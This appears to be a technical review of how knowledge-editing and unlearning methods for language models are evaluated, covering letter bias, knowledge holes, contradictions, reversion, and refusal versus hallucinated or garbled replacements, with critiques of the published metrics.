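Confirming that a model gives the same letter to most multiple-choice questions requires counting its answers. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) did this in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, after compressing a small Qwen model so that most of its weights could take only three values. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU and answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions.

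They then checked whether the model still had the knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the correct answer from its internal activations. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time for the original model and 26.7% for the compressed one. The compressed model had lost the knowledge as well as the ability to choose between letters, which the MMLU score could not have shown. An edited model might keep the knowledge and lose only the ability to choose between letters.

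Counts of the letters a model chooses also need to be compared with the unedited model's counts, because unedited models can strongly prefer certain letters. Zheng and colleagues tested an older Llama model on 1,000 questions in which each letter was correct equally often, and found that it chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that when the options were shuffled for 13 models that seemed to favour one answer, 11 kept choosing "A" regardless of which option it labelled.

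A useful check is to compare a model's multiple-choice score with the score it would get by always giving the letter it chooses most often. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) does this for Jais, which chose C for 59.6% of Arabic questions. Jais scored 30.8%, and always answering C would have scored 23.7%.

Open-ended answers would distinguish the possible causes more directly. Suppose we ask a collapsed Mistral model for the capital of Peru. If it writes "Lima", it has kept the fact and failed only at the letter format. If it writes "Quito", it may have drifted, and if it writes "A A A A", it has broken down. Comparing a few dozen such answers with the unedited model's would reveal more about the cause than 14,042 letter answers.

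### Knowledge holes after unlearning

A model can keep its MMLU score after unlearning and still fail badly on other questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They call these failures knowledge holes, and exclude any question that could be answered from the forget set.

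The first test used harmless questions related to the removed content. A language model wrote them using keywords from harmful texts. If a text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. After filtering, 161 questions remained for three methods used to unlearn material on topics such as drugs and weapons, and 105 for RMU, which was used to unlearn hazardous biology.

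To find failures further from the forget set, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. An invalid question received no reward, and one that made the unlearned model produce gibberish received the maximum of 10. Other poor answers brought smaller rewards, and the model received a bonus for varied questions. They kept only the questions that had scored 10, then removed any that were invalid, overlapped with the forget set or nearly duplicated another question.

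An LLM judge graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of answers with the lowest grade after unlearning. Before unlearning, this percentage was zero for the nearby questions and at most 1% for the searched ones. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended tasks that a judge also grades out of 10.

| Method | Nearby questions (%) | Searched questions (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) | MT-Bench, before and after |
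|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5, 51.2 | 6.7, 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5, 51.6 | 6.7, 5.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5, 53.6 | 6.7, 6.0 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5, 57.4 | 7.3, 7.0 |

The 98.7% figure represents 74 of 75 questions, all of which Ko and colleagues selected because the RMU model had already answered them with gibberish. It shows that the failures recur when someone asks again, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The nearby questions give a better idea of frequency because they were not selected for earlier failures, but they share keywords with the removed content, so they mostly measure over-forgetting.

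Even the searched questions may not be fully unrelated. Ko and colleagues found that the searched and nearby questions for RMU were similar in meaning, and suggest that the search stayed close to the removed biology. One failure was on a general question about how virology relates to other sciences. For the other three methods, the searched questions were somewhat more varied than the nearby ones, so they are better evidence of drift.

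Standard benchmarks missed most of this for several reasons. They use the same fixed questions for every model, while each unlearning method leaves gaps in different areas of knowledge. An average over thousands of questions can hide a small area of complete failure. MMLU requires only a letter as the answer, so it doesn't test whether the model can still write an answer. TruthfulQA scores even rose after unlearning with the first three methods, probably because the retain set included TruthfulQA questions.

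MT-Bench detected some of the damage. After unlearning with LLMU, the model's score fell by 1.6 points out of 10, nearly a quarter of its original score, although Ko and colleagues call the changes on standard benchmarks modest. MT-Bench requires written answers, which may explain why the score fell when the MMLU score hardly changed.

Adding the discovered questions to the retain set didn't solve the problem. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU's unlearning three times with the latest holes added to the set, and each new search found questions with failure rates between 87% and 95%. These rates also come from questions selected for failure, so they can't show whether the number of holes shrank. Running the same search on the original model would provide a baseline.

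### Damage from repeated edits

Small losses can accumulate over many edits. If each edit preserved 99.9% of the unrelated facts the model still knew, and the losses were independent, 1,000 edits would leave only

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

of them. A locality test after one edit would look almost perfect. Real losses aren't independent, since one edit can disturb the same weights as another, so the total could be better or worse than this.

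Yang and colleagues measured the combined effect of 1,000 consecutive edits by letting the model generate answers freely and having an LLM judge them. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, including those on the unrelated questions that test locality.

| Method | New answers given (%) | Unrelated answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
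| WISE | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 2.2 | 100.0 |

Four of the five methods destroyed nearly all the unrelated answers, although side effects had been minor when the researchers made each edit to a fresh model. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but the edited model almost never gave the new answers. An editor that did nothing would score about the same, so low drift means little unless the edits also worked. GRACE also distorts the average locality, which was 21% across the three models that Yang and colleagues tested but about 4% without GRACE.

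A score of zero probably reflects general breakdown more than the loss of thousands of separate facts. Yang and colleagues also found that later edits damaged earlier ones. They used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, and success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, where errors can't build up between batches, but success was still below 30%. Fine-tuning did best with one edit at a time.

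These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer editors are designed to prevent such damage. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, models edited with RLEdit, UltraEdit or AlphaEdit gave most of the 1,000 new answers, but this doesn't show whether they retained unrelated facts, such as the capital of Peru. AlphaEdit is meant to protect unrelated facts, but it caused both Mistral models' MMLU scores to collapse.

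## Contradiction between old and new facts

An edited model contradicts itself if it makes two claims that can't both be true, such as dating the discovery of the double helix to both 1955 and 1953. The two claims may appear in the same sentence or in answers to different users a week apart, so a test that only checks for conflicts within a single answer can miss the contradiction.

| Where the conflict lies | Example after the edit to 1955 | Can a test of a single answer find it? |
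|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | The text gives 1955, then mentions "the breakthrough of 1953" | Yes, if the answer is long enough |
| Between answers to different questions | "1955" when asked for the year, "yes" when asked whether it was 1953 | No |
| Between the reasoning and the final answer | The written reasoning settles on 1953, but the answer is 1955 | Only if the tester reads the reasoning too |
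| Between the new fact and a retained fact that entails the old one | "1955" for the discovery, "nine years" for the gap before the 1962 Nobel Prize | Only if one answer happens to contain both |

The conflict in the last row is a missed consequence, and it is a contradiction only if the edit worked. A model that still dates the discovery to 1953 and counts nine years has not learned the new fact, but its answers are consistent. The tester therefore has to ask both questions and count the cases where the model states the new fact but still gives the old answer about its consequence.

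The chance of seeing a contradiction also depends on how many replies are compared. If a model gives 1955 in 95% of independent replies and 1953 in the rest, two replies will disagree about 10% of the time ($2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$), and a larger set is more likely to contain a disagreement.

### Overlap with under-forgetting

An answer that gives both 1953 and 1955 shows under-forgetting as well as a contradiction. If the dates are in separate answers, a grader who reads them one at a time will mark one as under-forgetting and the other as a success, and will miss the contradiction unless they compare the two.

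Graders should record under-forgetting and contradiction as separate labels, because neither implies the other. A model that always answers with the old date, 1953, under-forgets without contradicting itself, while one that answers 1955 once and 1957 the next time contradicts itself even though the old date is gone. Allowing only one label per edit also distorts the counts. If 10 of 100 edits leave only the old date and another 20 leave both dates, the under-forgetting rate is 10% if graders label the 20 mixed cases as contradictions and 30% if they label them as under-forgetting.

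This may have affected Luo and colleagues' failure table. All four of their examples of contradiction pair the old fact with the new one, so each is also an example of under-forgetting. But for editing they report 30% contradiction and 20% under-forgetting. If both figures describe the same answers, at least a third of the contradictions either didn't involve the old fact or received only one of the two labels.

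Their 12% for contradiction after unlearning probably depends on their unusual set-up, which trained the model towards a new date. If unlearning only removes a fact, there is no new fact for the old one to contradict. The model could still contradict itself by saying it doesn't know the date and then giving it.

An answer can also mention both dates without contradicting itself. "Formerly dated to 1953, the discovery took place in 1955", "in 1955, not 1953" and "in 1955, though some textbooks give 1953" all assert only 1955. To tell such answers from contradictions, a grader should note what time each statement refers to and whose view it reports, then check whether all the statements could be true together. If the model adds that historians corrected the date in 2019, it has probably invented the correction, which is a hallucination rather than a contradiction.

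### A conflict rate without a baseline

Luo and colleagues define their conflict rate as the "proportion of queries where the model simultaneously supports mutually inconsistent statements". In their example, a model gives Paris as the capital of Germany in one context and of France in another. They plot the rate for editing and for unlearning at each of three question levels, and all six curves lie between about 22% and 30%.

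It is unclear what these curves measure. The benchmark's "conflict" questions have four options, and a single-letter answer can't express two incompatible statements. Finding a contradiction would take at least two answers, but the definition doesn't specify which ones to compare. The sample questions don't set the old fact against the new one either. The DNA question mentions 1952 and 1953, although the edit changes the date to 1955, and the general relativity question mentions 1915 and 1916, although the edit changes the date to 1920. The conflict rate also isn't the share of wrong answers to these questions, since accuracy on them after editing was between 32% and 37%, which would put that share above 60%.

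The curves also start after one training example, so they don't show how often the unchanged model contradicted itself. The changes caused all of the conflict if that rate was zero, but added at most eight points if it was already 22%. The range also includes 25%, the rate at which a random guess picks any particular option, so guessing may explain part of the conflict.

The remedy is a no-change control, which lets the tester count the facts on which the model became inconsistent:

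$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_{\theta'}(i)\,\big(1-k_{\theta}(i)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of facts, $k_\theta(i)$ is 1 if the old model contradicts itself on fact $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $k_{\theta'}(i)$ is the same for the changed model.

Luo and colleagues also infer contradictions from a gap in average accuracy between direct and reverse questions. Averages can't establish this, because a model that gives the new answer to half the questions of each kind may be consistent about every fact or about none.

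### Reversion later in an answer

A model may state the new fact and then return to the old one. To catch this, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer and omits the old one. A test that compares the probabilities of the two answers, or stops after the first few words, would miss the reversion.

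The researchers also put a sentence in front of the prompt to test whether it would bring back the old fact. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might name either sport, or something related to the old one, such as FIBA, basketball's governing body. The table gives success rates for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. CoRE is their own method, which varies the preceding text during the edit and penalises differences in the model's activations.

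| Preceding sentence | Unedited (%) | MEMIT (%) | CoRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Names something related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

A related word alone lowered MEMIT's success by 18 points. The fall to 46.4% is harder to interpret, because text that follows a sentence about basketball may reasonably mention basketball again. A model can also meet the criterion without learning the new fact. When the preceding sentence named the new answer, the unedited model succeeded 40.1% of the time, presumably by repeating it.

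The score also depends on output length. In another test, Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens, and MEMIT scored 86.5% with the related sentences, compared with 72.7% before. Old answers that appear after the tenth token probably explain most of the difference. In the same 10-token test, success fell further, to 73.9%, when the sentence came from the user in a chat instead of directly before the prompt.

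The criterion's main weakness is that it depends on which words appear, not on what the text asserts about them. Park and colleagues print five examples of reversion, but only one is a clear contradiction. In that example, the model places the Spanish city of Melilla in Europe, then calls it the northernmost city in Africa. In another, the model gives Jalil Lespert's mother tongue as Dutch and adds that he has a good understanding of French, which is possible for a Dutch speaker. In a third, the model says Guillaume Durand was pope, and the text is counted as a reversion because it then calls him the bishop of Rome, a title every pope holds.

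"Formerly dated to 1953" and "not 1953" would fail for the same reason. A text that dates the double helix to 1955, "the year of the first ascent of Everest", would pass, although that ascent was in 1953. The criterion is useful for finding suspicious answers, but someone still has to read them.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the self-refutation rate. It counts answers in which the model asserts the new fact, then denies it and returns to the old one, as judged by another language model. It would not count the example of Lespert's French.

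The tests covered five editing methods on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the fact, the model gave the new answer and then reversed it for between 4.1% and 29.3% of edits, depending on the method. A second question offered both the old and the new answer and invited the model to say more about the subject. When an edit counted as refuted if either question caused a reversal, the rate was near 30% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. These rates should be read alongside an ordinary success score, because a model that never gives the new answer would have a rate of zero.

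Li and colleagues tested whether faulty editing algorithms caused the contradictions by taking an unedited model, writing the new answer at the start of its reply and letting it continue. A Qwen2.5 model refuted the answer in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also gave a reason for the change, the rate fell to 6.6%. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the reason might be that engineers dismantled and moved it under a diplomatic agreement.

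They conclude that overwriting an isolated fact inevitably produces contradictions, but the experiment doesn't show this. The unedited model had never learned the new fact, and a good model should correct false statements. Edited models refuted themselves much less often than the unedited model, at most 57.6% of the time in the main experiments, so editing does weaken the old fact. The effect of the explanation is more informative. A method that trains such explanations into the weights lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 11.9% in those experiments.

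### Conflict between separate answers

A model that never reverts to the old fact within an answer may still accept it when someone else states it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. They then trained the models further on sentences that gave a new answer in place of the old one.

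When asked open questions, the models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but they often confirmed both when asked yes-or-no questions. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and suggest that it arises because the new sentences, like most news reports, never said that the old answer was wrong.

Confirming both the old and the new answer is a contradiction for a discovery date, but not always for a cure, since a disease can have more than one. A model that says yes to everything would also confirm both answers, so the researchers included questions whose correct answer was no. The result comes from models trained further on invented facts, and methods such as ROME may behave differently. But these models would look fully updated on a test that asked only for the fact itself.

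More recent evidence suggests that old and new facts seldom blend within a single answer. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models multi-step questions in an ordinary chat format, and an LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact. With ROME edits to Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the answers scored 5, 24.2% scored 0, and the remaining 19% fell in between. Ye and colleagues describe this as close to all or nothing, because the model either carries the new fact through the whole chain of reasoning or doesn't use it.

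This pattern makes contradictions within an answer less likely, but many answers could still contradict each other. ROME scored 100% when the test asked for the edited fact directly, so in the cases that scored 0, the model gave the new fact in one test but didn't use it in another. The score doesn't measure whether the model used the old fact instead, so 24.2% is only a rough guide to how often the old and new facts conflict.

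### Reasoning that disagrees with the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the reasoning ends on one date and the final answer gives another, the model has contradicted itself. If both give the old date, 1953, the model has only under-forgotten. Reasoning that considers 1953 and then rejects it is not a contradiction, so the tester has to compare the final answer with the conclusion of the reasoning.

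*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies edits to models that reason about images, and uses the term "spurious success" for an edit that scores well under teacher forcing although the model's own reasoning contradicts it. In its example, an edit identifies the UNAM Central Library in Mexico City as Brasenose College, Oxford, and the model then sees a photograph of the library. The edit scores nearly perfectly under teacher forcing because the model has no chance to reason. When the model writes freely, it recognises the library, rejects the edit and gives the old answer. Its reasoning and answer agree with each other but conflict with the score.

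Their main measure, grounded success, requires the final answer to match the edit and the reasoning to rely on the edited fact. An LLM judge checks both. They also measure whether an irrelevant edit affects the reasoning, and whether multi-step reasoning uses the edited fact or reverts to what the image shows. The next table shows how Vision-R1, a reasoning model, performs when asked about a new photograph of the same subject. LoRA is a simpler method related to AdaLoRA, and LiveEdit adds small modules to the model.

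| Method | Grounded success, image fits the edit (%) | Grounded success, image contradicts the edit (%) | Reasoning in the required format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.7 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 73.4 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 35.8 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| LiveEdit | 1.2 | 0.6 | 53.9 |
| IKE | 57.2 | 10.8 | 85.5 |

In a comparison on 200 samples, grounded success on this model was 5.5 to 99 points lower than teacher-forced accuracy. This gap is not a contradiction rate, because wrong answers and broken outputs also count as failures. WISE had the largest gap, and 68% of its outputs were repetitive or garbled. It is also unclear exactly what grounded success measures. LoRA scored 73.4% although none of its outputs had reasoning in the required format, so the judge must have accepted other evidence that the model relied on the edit.

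IKE shows the reasoning most clearly because it doesn't change the model's weights. Its success fell from 57.2% to 10.8% when the image contradicted the edit. In its reasoning, the model typically described the image, noted the conflict and then answered from the image. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ability to reason against an edit, since LLaVA-1.5, a model without written reasoning, still scored 92.3%. But Qwen2.5-VL, which they also describe as lacking built-in reasoning, scored only 6.1%. Trusting a photograph over a false statement in the prompt is also sensible, even though it counts as a failed edit.

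Text-only models show a similar problem. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edited reasoning models can produce the correct next token, but their reasoning often returns to the outdated fact. A tester who scores only that token will count the edit as a success, and one who reads only the final answer won't know whether the reasoning agreed with it.

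## Hallucination, refusal and unreadable text in place of the removed answer

Knowledge editing gives the model a replacement answer, while unlearning only rules out the old one. If a developer removes 1953 as the year the double helix was discovered and a user asks for the year, the model might refuse, invent another date, write a sentence that avoids the question or output unreadable text.

| Response | Definition | Example |
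|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer or states that it doesn't know | "I don't have reliable information about that date." |
| Hallucinated substitute | The model gives a specific answer that is false or unsupported | "Scientists discovered it in 1948." |
| Evasive answer | The text is readable and on topic but neither answers nor declines | "The discovery changed biology." |
| Unreadable text | The text is repetitive, broken or meaningless | "helix 19 the the the" |

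The type of response doesn't show whether the fact remains in the model. "I can't discuss the 1953 discovery" is a refusal that reveals the date, and broken text can also contain it. Graders should record disclosure separately from response type. Evasive answers need the most care, because an answer like "in the early 1950s" still reveals the approximate date even though it omits the exact year.

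### Where the probability goes

A model's probabilities for its next token add up to 1, so training that lowers one must raise others. Suppose that before unlearning, a model has the probabilities in the table. If training lowers the probability of 1953 to zero and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, each of them becomes five times as likely.

| Answer | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
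| 1953 | 80 | 0 |
| 1952 | 12 | 60 |
| Another year | 7 | 35 |
| A refusal | 1 | 5 |

The model now gives a wrong year 95% of the time, although no training example contained a wrong year. Real training changes weights that affect every answer, so the shares of the remaining answers won't stay in exact proportion. But an objective that only penalises 1953 doesn't favour a refusal over a wrong year.

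The probability can also move to a rewording of the old answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. In one of its examples, an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording was only 0.06, so a measure based on that wording would suggest that the model had forgotten the fact, even though it still stated it.

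Gradient ascent often ends in unreadable text because it keeps pushing after the answer has gone. If a token has probability $p$ and $u$ is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial u} = 1-p .$$

The push on the score is weak while the model is sure of the answer and strongest once $p$ is close to zero, when there is nothing left to remove. In the same paper, a model unlearned with gradient ascent answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating "always". This reply got 0.00 on all three automatic measures, the best possible score for forgetting.

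Some methods aim for uncertainty directly. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V - H(p_t)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text to forget and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The entropy $H(p_t)$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability at token $t$, and $\tau$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The penalty stops when the entropy reaches $\tau \log V$, which is the entropy of $V^{\tau}$ equally likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and $\tau = 0.5$, that is about 358 tokens. A model that picks among hundreds of near-equal candidates at every step will rarely write a sentence. With $\tau = 0.1$ the figure is about three, and the text could stay readable.

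A refusal target specifies what should replace the removed answer. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning That Lasts* that without such a target, a model tends to output random tokens. Their method, JensUn, uses the target phrase "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. If the original answer is a single token, the target is probably just "No", and the training doesn't cover what comes next. This may explain a JensUn reply printed by Peleg and colleagues, which starts with "No" and turns into repetitions of "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani".

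The strength of the training also matters. Singh and colleagues derived the size of the push towards a refusal token that currently has probability $q$. With KL divergence, which here amounts to ordinary training on the refusal, it is

$$2(1-q),$$

and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence that JensUn uses, it is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.01$ these are 1.98 and about 0.05. Nothing counters the large push at the start, because the model's outputs on the retain set still match the original model's. In their experiment, training with KL divergence lowered the quality of the model's general answers early on, and further training didn't restore it.

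JensUn++ also teaches the model to break off an answer it has started. Half of the training weight goes to refusing straight after the question, and the other half to refusing after one or more tokens of the old answer. When Peleg and colleagues left out the second half, the model still revealed 48% of the Challenger facts, even though its training error had fallen almost to zero. It had learned to refuse the training questions but still gave the facts in other answers.

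### Unreadable answers in SUITE

Peleg and colleagues measured how often models wrote gibberish when asked about facts they should have forgotten. The table shows the results for each method after the models had unlearned all four SUITE topics one after another.

| Method | Llama: unreadable answers (%) | Llama: facts revealed (%) | Mistral: unreadable answers (%) | Mistral: facts revealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
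| No change | 0.4 | 95 | 0.2 | 88 |
| Gradient difference | 84.1 | 38 | 94.1 | 6 |
| PDU | 79.6 | 33 | 58.0 | 15 |
| JensUn | 77.2 | 14 | 73.2 | 4 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 29 | 12.8 | 36 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 | 3 |

For gradient difference on Llama, the rate of unreadable text and the share of facts revealed add up to more than 100%. The first is an average over all answers, while the second is a worst case across them. A model can therefore write nonsense in most of its replies and still reveal the fact in another.

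The nonsense was largely confined to the removed topics. After gradient difference, the Llama model scored 57.2% on MMLU, down from 58.0%. Peleg and colleagues also had a judge compare each model's answers to everyday requests with the unchanged model's, with 50% meaning equal quality. Gradient difference scored 47.4%, while NPO scored 37.5% despite producing far less gibberish on the forget questions. A tester therefore can't judge general damage by how readable a model's answers about the forget set are.

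The gibberish labels look reliable. Fourteen people checked the LLM judge's labels and disagreed with the judge in 4 of 278 cases. Their instructions were to ignore correctness, so a fluent falsehood counted as readable and a correct answer within broken text counted as gibberish. The models could write at most 50 tokens, so the test would have missed any breakdown after that point.

A method with a low rate of gibberish can still give harmful answers. One question was about the widely publicised 2007 incident that came to define a pop star's personal crisis, and the correct answer was that she had shaved her head. NPO's three-word reply was readable, but it was a false sexual claim about a living person. Gradient difference produced partly broken text that included allegations of serious crimes. SUITE has no separate rate for such inventions, so NPO's 25% gibberish rate doesn't show how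 many of its other replies were refusals, falsehoods or correct answers.

### Answers from reasoning models

A reasoning model can fail at more points because it has to keep the removed fact out of its reasoning, finish reasoning and then write an answer. Two groups tested this on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU that adds written reasoning to each answer.

In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by hand into three types, which can overlap. In hallucinated fabrication, the model replaces the fact with an unsupported claim. In a structural break, the reasoning is empty or never closes properly. In language collapse, the text turns repetitive or incoherent. When they asked for the genre of an invented author, a model unlearned with gradient ascent listed unsupported book titles and a major prize, and then answered "Kazakhstani Literature". A model unlearned with R²MU, which adapts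 RMU to reasoning models, wrote a fragment of reasoning and no answer.

They also traced these failures to the training objectives:

- After **gradient ascent**, probability moved from the removed fact to other specific answers instead of to words of refusal, with a peak near the final answer.
- With **PO**, a baseline that trains towards refusals, they scored the reasoning and the answer separately for resemblance to a refusal and found little connection between the scores. The model could still reason its way to the removed content.
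- With **R²MU**, the disturbance in the activations spread from the reasoning to the point where the model should stop reasoning and answer.

Yan and colleagues first measure the damage with automatic checks. An output fails if it lacks the marker that closes the reasoning, if the reasoning has fewer than 20 tokens or the answer fewer than two, if more than 40% of its four-token sequences are repeats, or if more than 10% of its characters are malformed. The table shows failure rates for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The harmful requests come from a second experiment, meant to remove dangerous behaviour.

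| Method | Failures on 40 author questions (%) | Failures on 230 harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23 | 23 |
| Gradient difference | 50 | 40 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0 | 22 |
| PO | 25 | 0 |
| R²MU | 95 | 88 |

Passing the checks only means the output is well formed. PO passed every check on the harmful requests, but in one printed example its output explained how to misuse a dead person's social security number.

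An LLM judge then scores the remaining outputs from 1 to 5 for natural reasoning and for the absence of invented content. Yan and colleagues combine these into the Natural Forgetting Response Score, or NFRS, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NFRS} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\frac{s_{\text{reasoning},i}+s_{\text{invention},i}}{2}.$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if output $i$ passes the automatic checks and 0 if it fails, and the two $s$ terms are the judge's scores. On the author questions, all five methods averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 for not inventing content, close to the minimum score.

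Those low scores don't prove that the models invented so much, because the judge never sees the correct answer and can't directly tell a surviving fact from an invented one. The unchanged model's NFRS was 0.98, so the judge accepted nearly all of its statements about the authors. Gradient ascent left many of the same facts in place, yet its outputs averaged 1.03 out of 5 for the absence of invention. At least one published score is also wrong by the paper's own formula. R²MU's NFRS of 0.35 on the harmful requests leaves out the automatic failures, which would lower it to 0.04.

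*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) gives a clearer breakdown. An LLM judge sorts the answers that don't leak the removed fact into hallucination, coherent refusal and collapse. The published rates can mislead because they are shares of these non-leaking answers only. For example, gradient ascent has a hallucination rate of 94.7% on the largest forget set, but only 76 of its 400 answers did not leak the fact. The next table converts the rates for that set into counts.

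| Method | Reveals the fact | Hallucination | Refusal | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient difference | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 |
| PO | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The first four methods failed mainly by leaving the fact in place. When the fact did disappear, the three methods based on gradient ascent nearly always replaced it with a made-up answer. R²MU's output revealed nothing because almost none of it was readable, so having only one hallucination doesn't show that it was accurate.

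The rates also vary with the size of the forget set. PO refused in 20 of 40 answers on the smallest set but in only 8 of 200 on the middle one. R²MU failed in 38 of 40 answers on the smallest set in both research groups' experiments. The groups disagree on gradient difference, as half of its outputs failed Yan and colleagues' automatic checks, while Maccoby and Wang found no collapse among its ten non-leaking answers. The groups labelled different sets of answers and trained the models separately, so neither figure describes gradient difference in general.

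REDaCT gets its perfect refusal rate without changing the model's weights. A small classifier checks the reasoning one sentence at a time. When it finds a leak, the system cuts the text there, inserts a trained vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets it continue. Maccoby and Wang trained the classifier and the vector on the same questions they used for testing. They also tried new questions that drew on several facts, and the model still refused nearly all of them. The weights still contain the facts, so anyone who can run the model without the classifier can recover them.

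Yan and colleagues' own method, GUARD, trains the refusal into the model's weights. A language model rewrites the original reasoning so that it ends in uncertainty, and the target model learns from the rewritten text. GUARD scored 0.92 on NFRS for the smallest forget set, but it removed facts less completely from the reasoning than from the answers. An audit of 400 rewritten examples found leaks in 15 and unsupported claims in 16, both failures that the training was meant to prevent.

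### The dispute over the right replacement

Peleg and colleagues call gibberish and harmful made-up answers unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds, and want models to refuse in clear sentences. Their argument is strongest when the question is about a real person, since a false allegation can do more damage than the private fact it replaces.

One drawback of this approach is over-refusal, in which the model also declines questions it should answer. On the tier of questions closest to the removed topics, accuracy with JensUn++ fell from 44.0% to 38.7% on Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% on Mistral. These losses include wrong answers as well as refusals, so to measure over-refusal itself, a tester would count refusals on the retain questions and subtract those the unchanged model already made. REDaCT's classifier raised no false alarms on its retain set, but those questions concern other authors,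 so they are easier to separate from the forget set than a question about the date of Challenger's first flight is from one about the Challenger disaster.

A refusal can also reveal what a developer removed. If a model answers questions about most local politicians but responds to questions about one of them with "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information", an outsider may guess that this person asked for deletion. Peleg and colleagues partly reduce this risk by basing the refusal on the model's usual reply to questions about things that don't exist, such as the currency of "Thalvoria". But they added "Unfortunately", which makes the reply less ordinary, because the plain sentence worked less well. With the plain sentence, the model still revealed 8% of the Challenger facts, and 48% after further training on retained material. Adding the word reduced these figures to 0% and 16%.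 The Mistral version, "Unfortunately, I can't assist with that", is an especially odd reply to a question about history.

BLADE sometimes outputs meaningless tokens when asked about removed facts, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues regard as a sign of real uncertainty. They prefer this to a believable wrong answer, which can mislead people, because nonsense shows that the information is missing. For example, if a home address has been removed, a realistic but false address could send someone to a stranger's door.

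This is a good argument against hallucinated substitutes, but it doesn't show that nonsense is better than a refusal. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues seem to accept this, since they suggest that developers convert the nonsense into "I don't know" before users see it. That conversion needs a reliable detector, and it produces a refusal, which could reveal the deletion like any other refusal. Nonsense also isn't always easy to recognize, as the partly broken answer with criminal allegations shows. The researchers' evaluation wouldn't detect this problem because it scores answer quality only on the retain questions.

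Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, set a different goal of making the model behave as if it had never seen the removed data. They point out that proof of a deletion also proves that the data was there and that someone asked for its removal. Distinctive refusals and nonsense both fail to meet this goal. They compared 11 unlearning methods on TOFU and rated only CEU, NPO, PDU and UNDIAL as fully resistant to an outsider who looks for abnormal answers, but all four failed the paper's test for retained knowledge.

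A model that never learned a fact may still invent an answer. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, a model trained without the TOFU authors guessed correctly on 16.9% of the questions, so it presumably guessed wrongly on many others. An unlearned model that invents details just as often would meet the standard, but that wouldn't help the people it invents details about.

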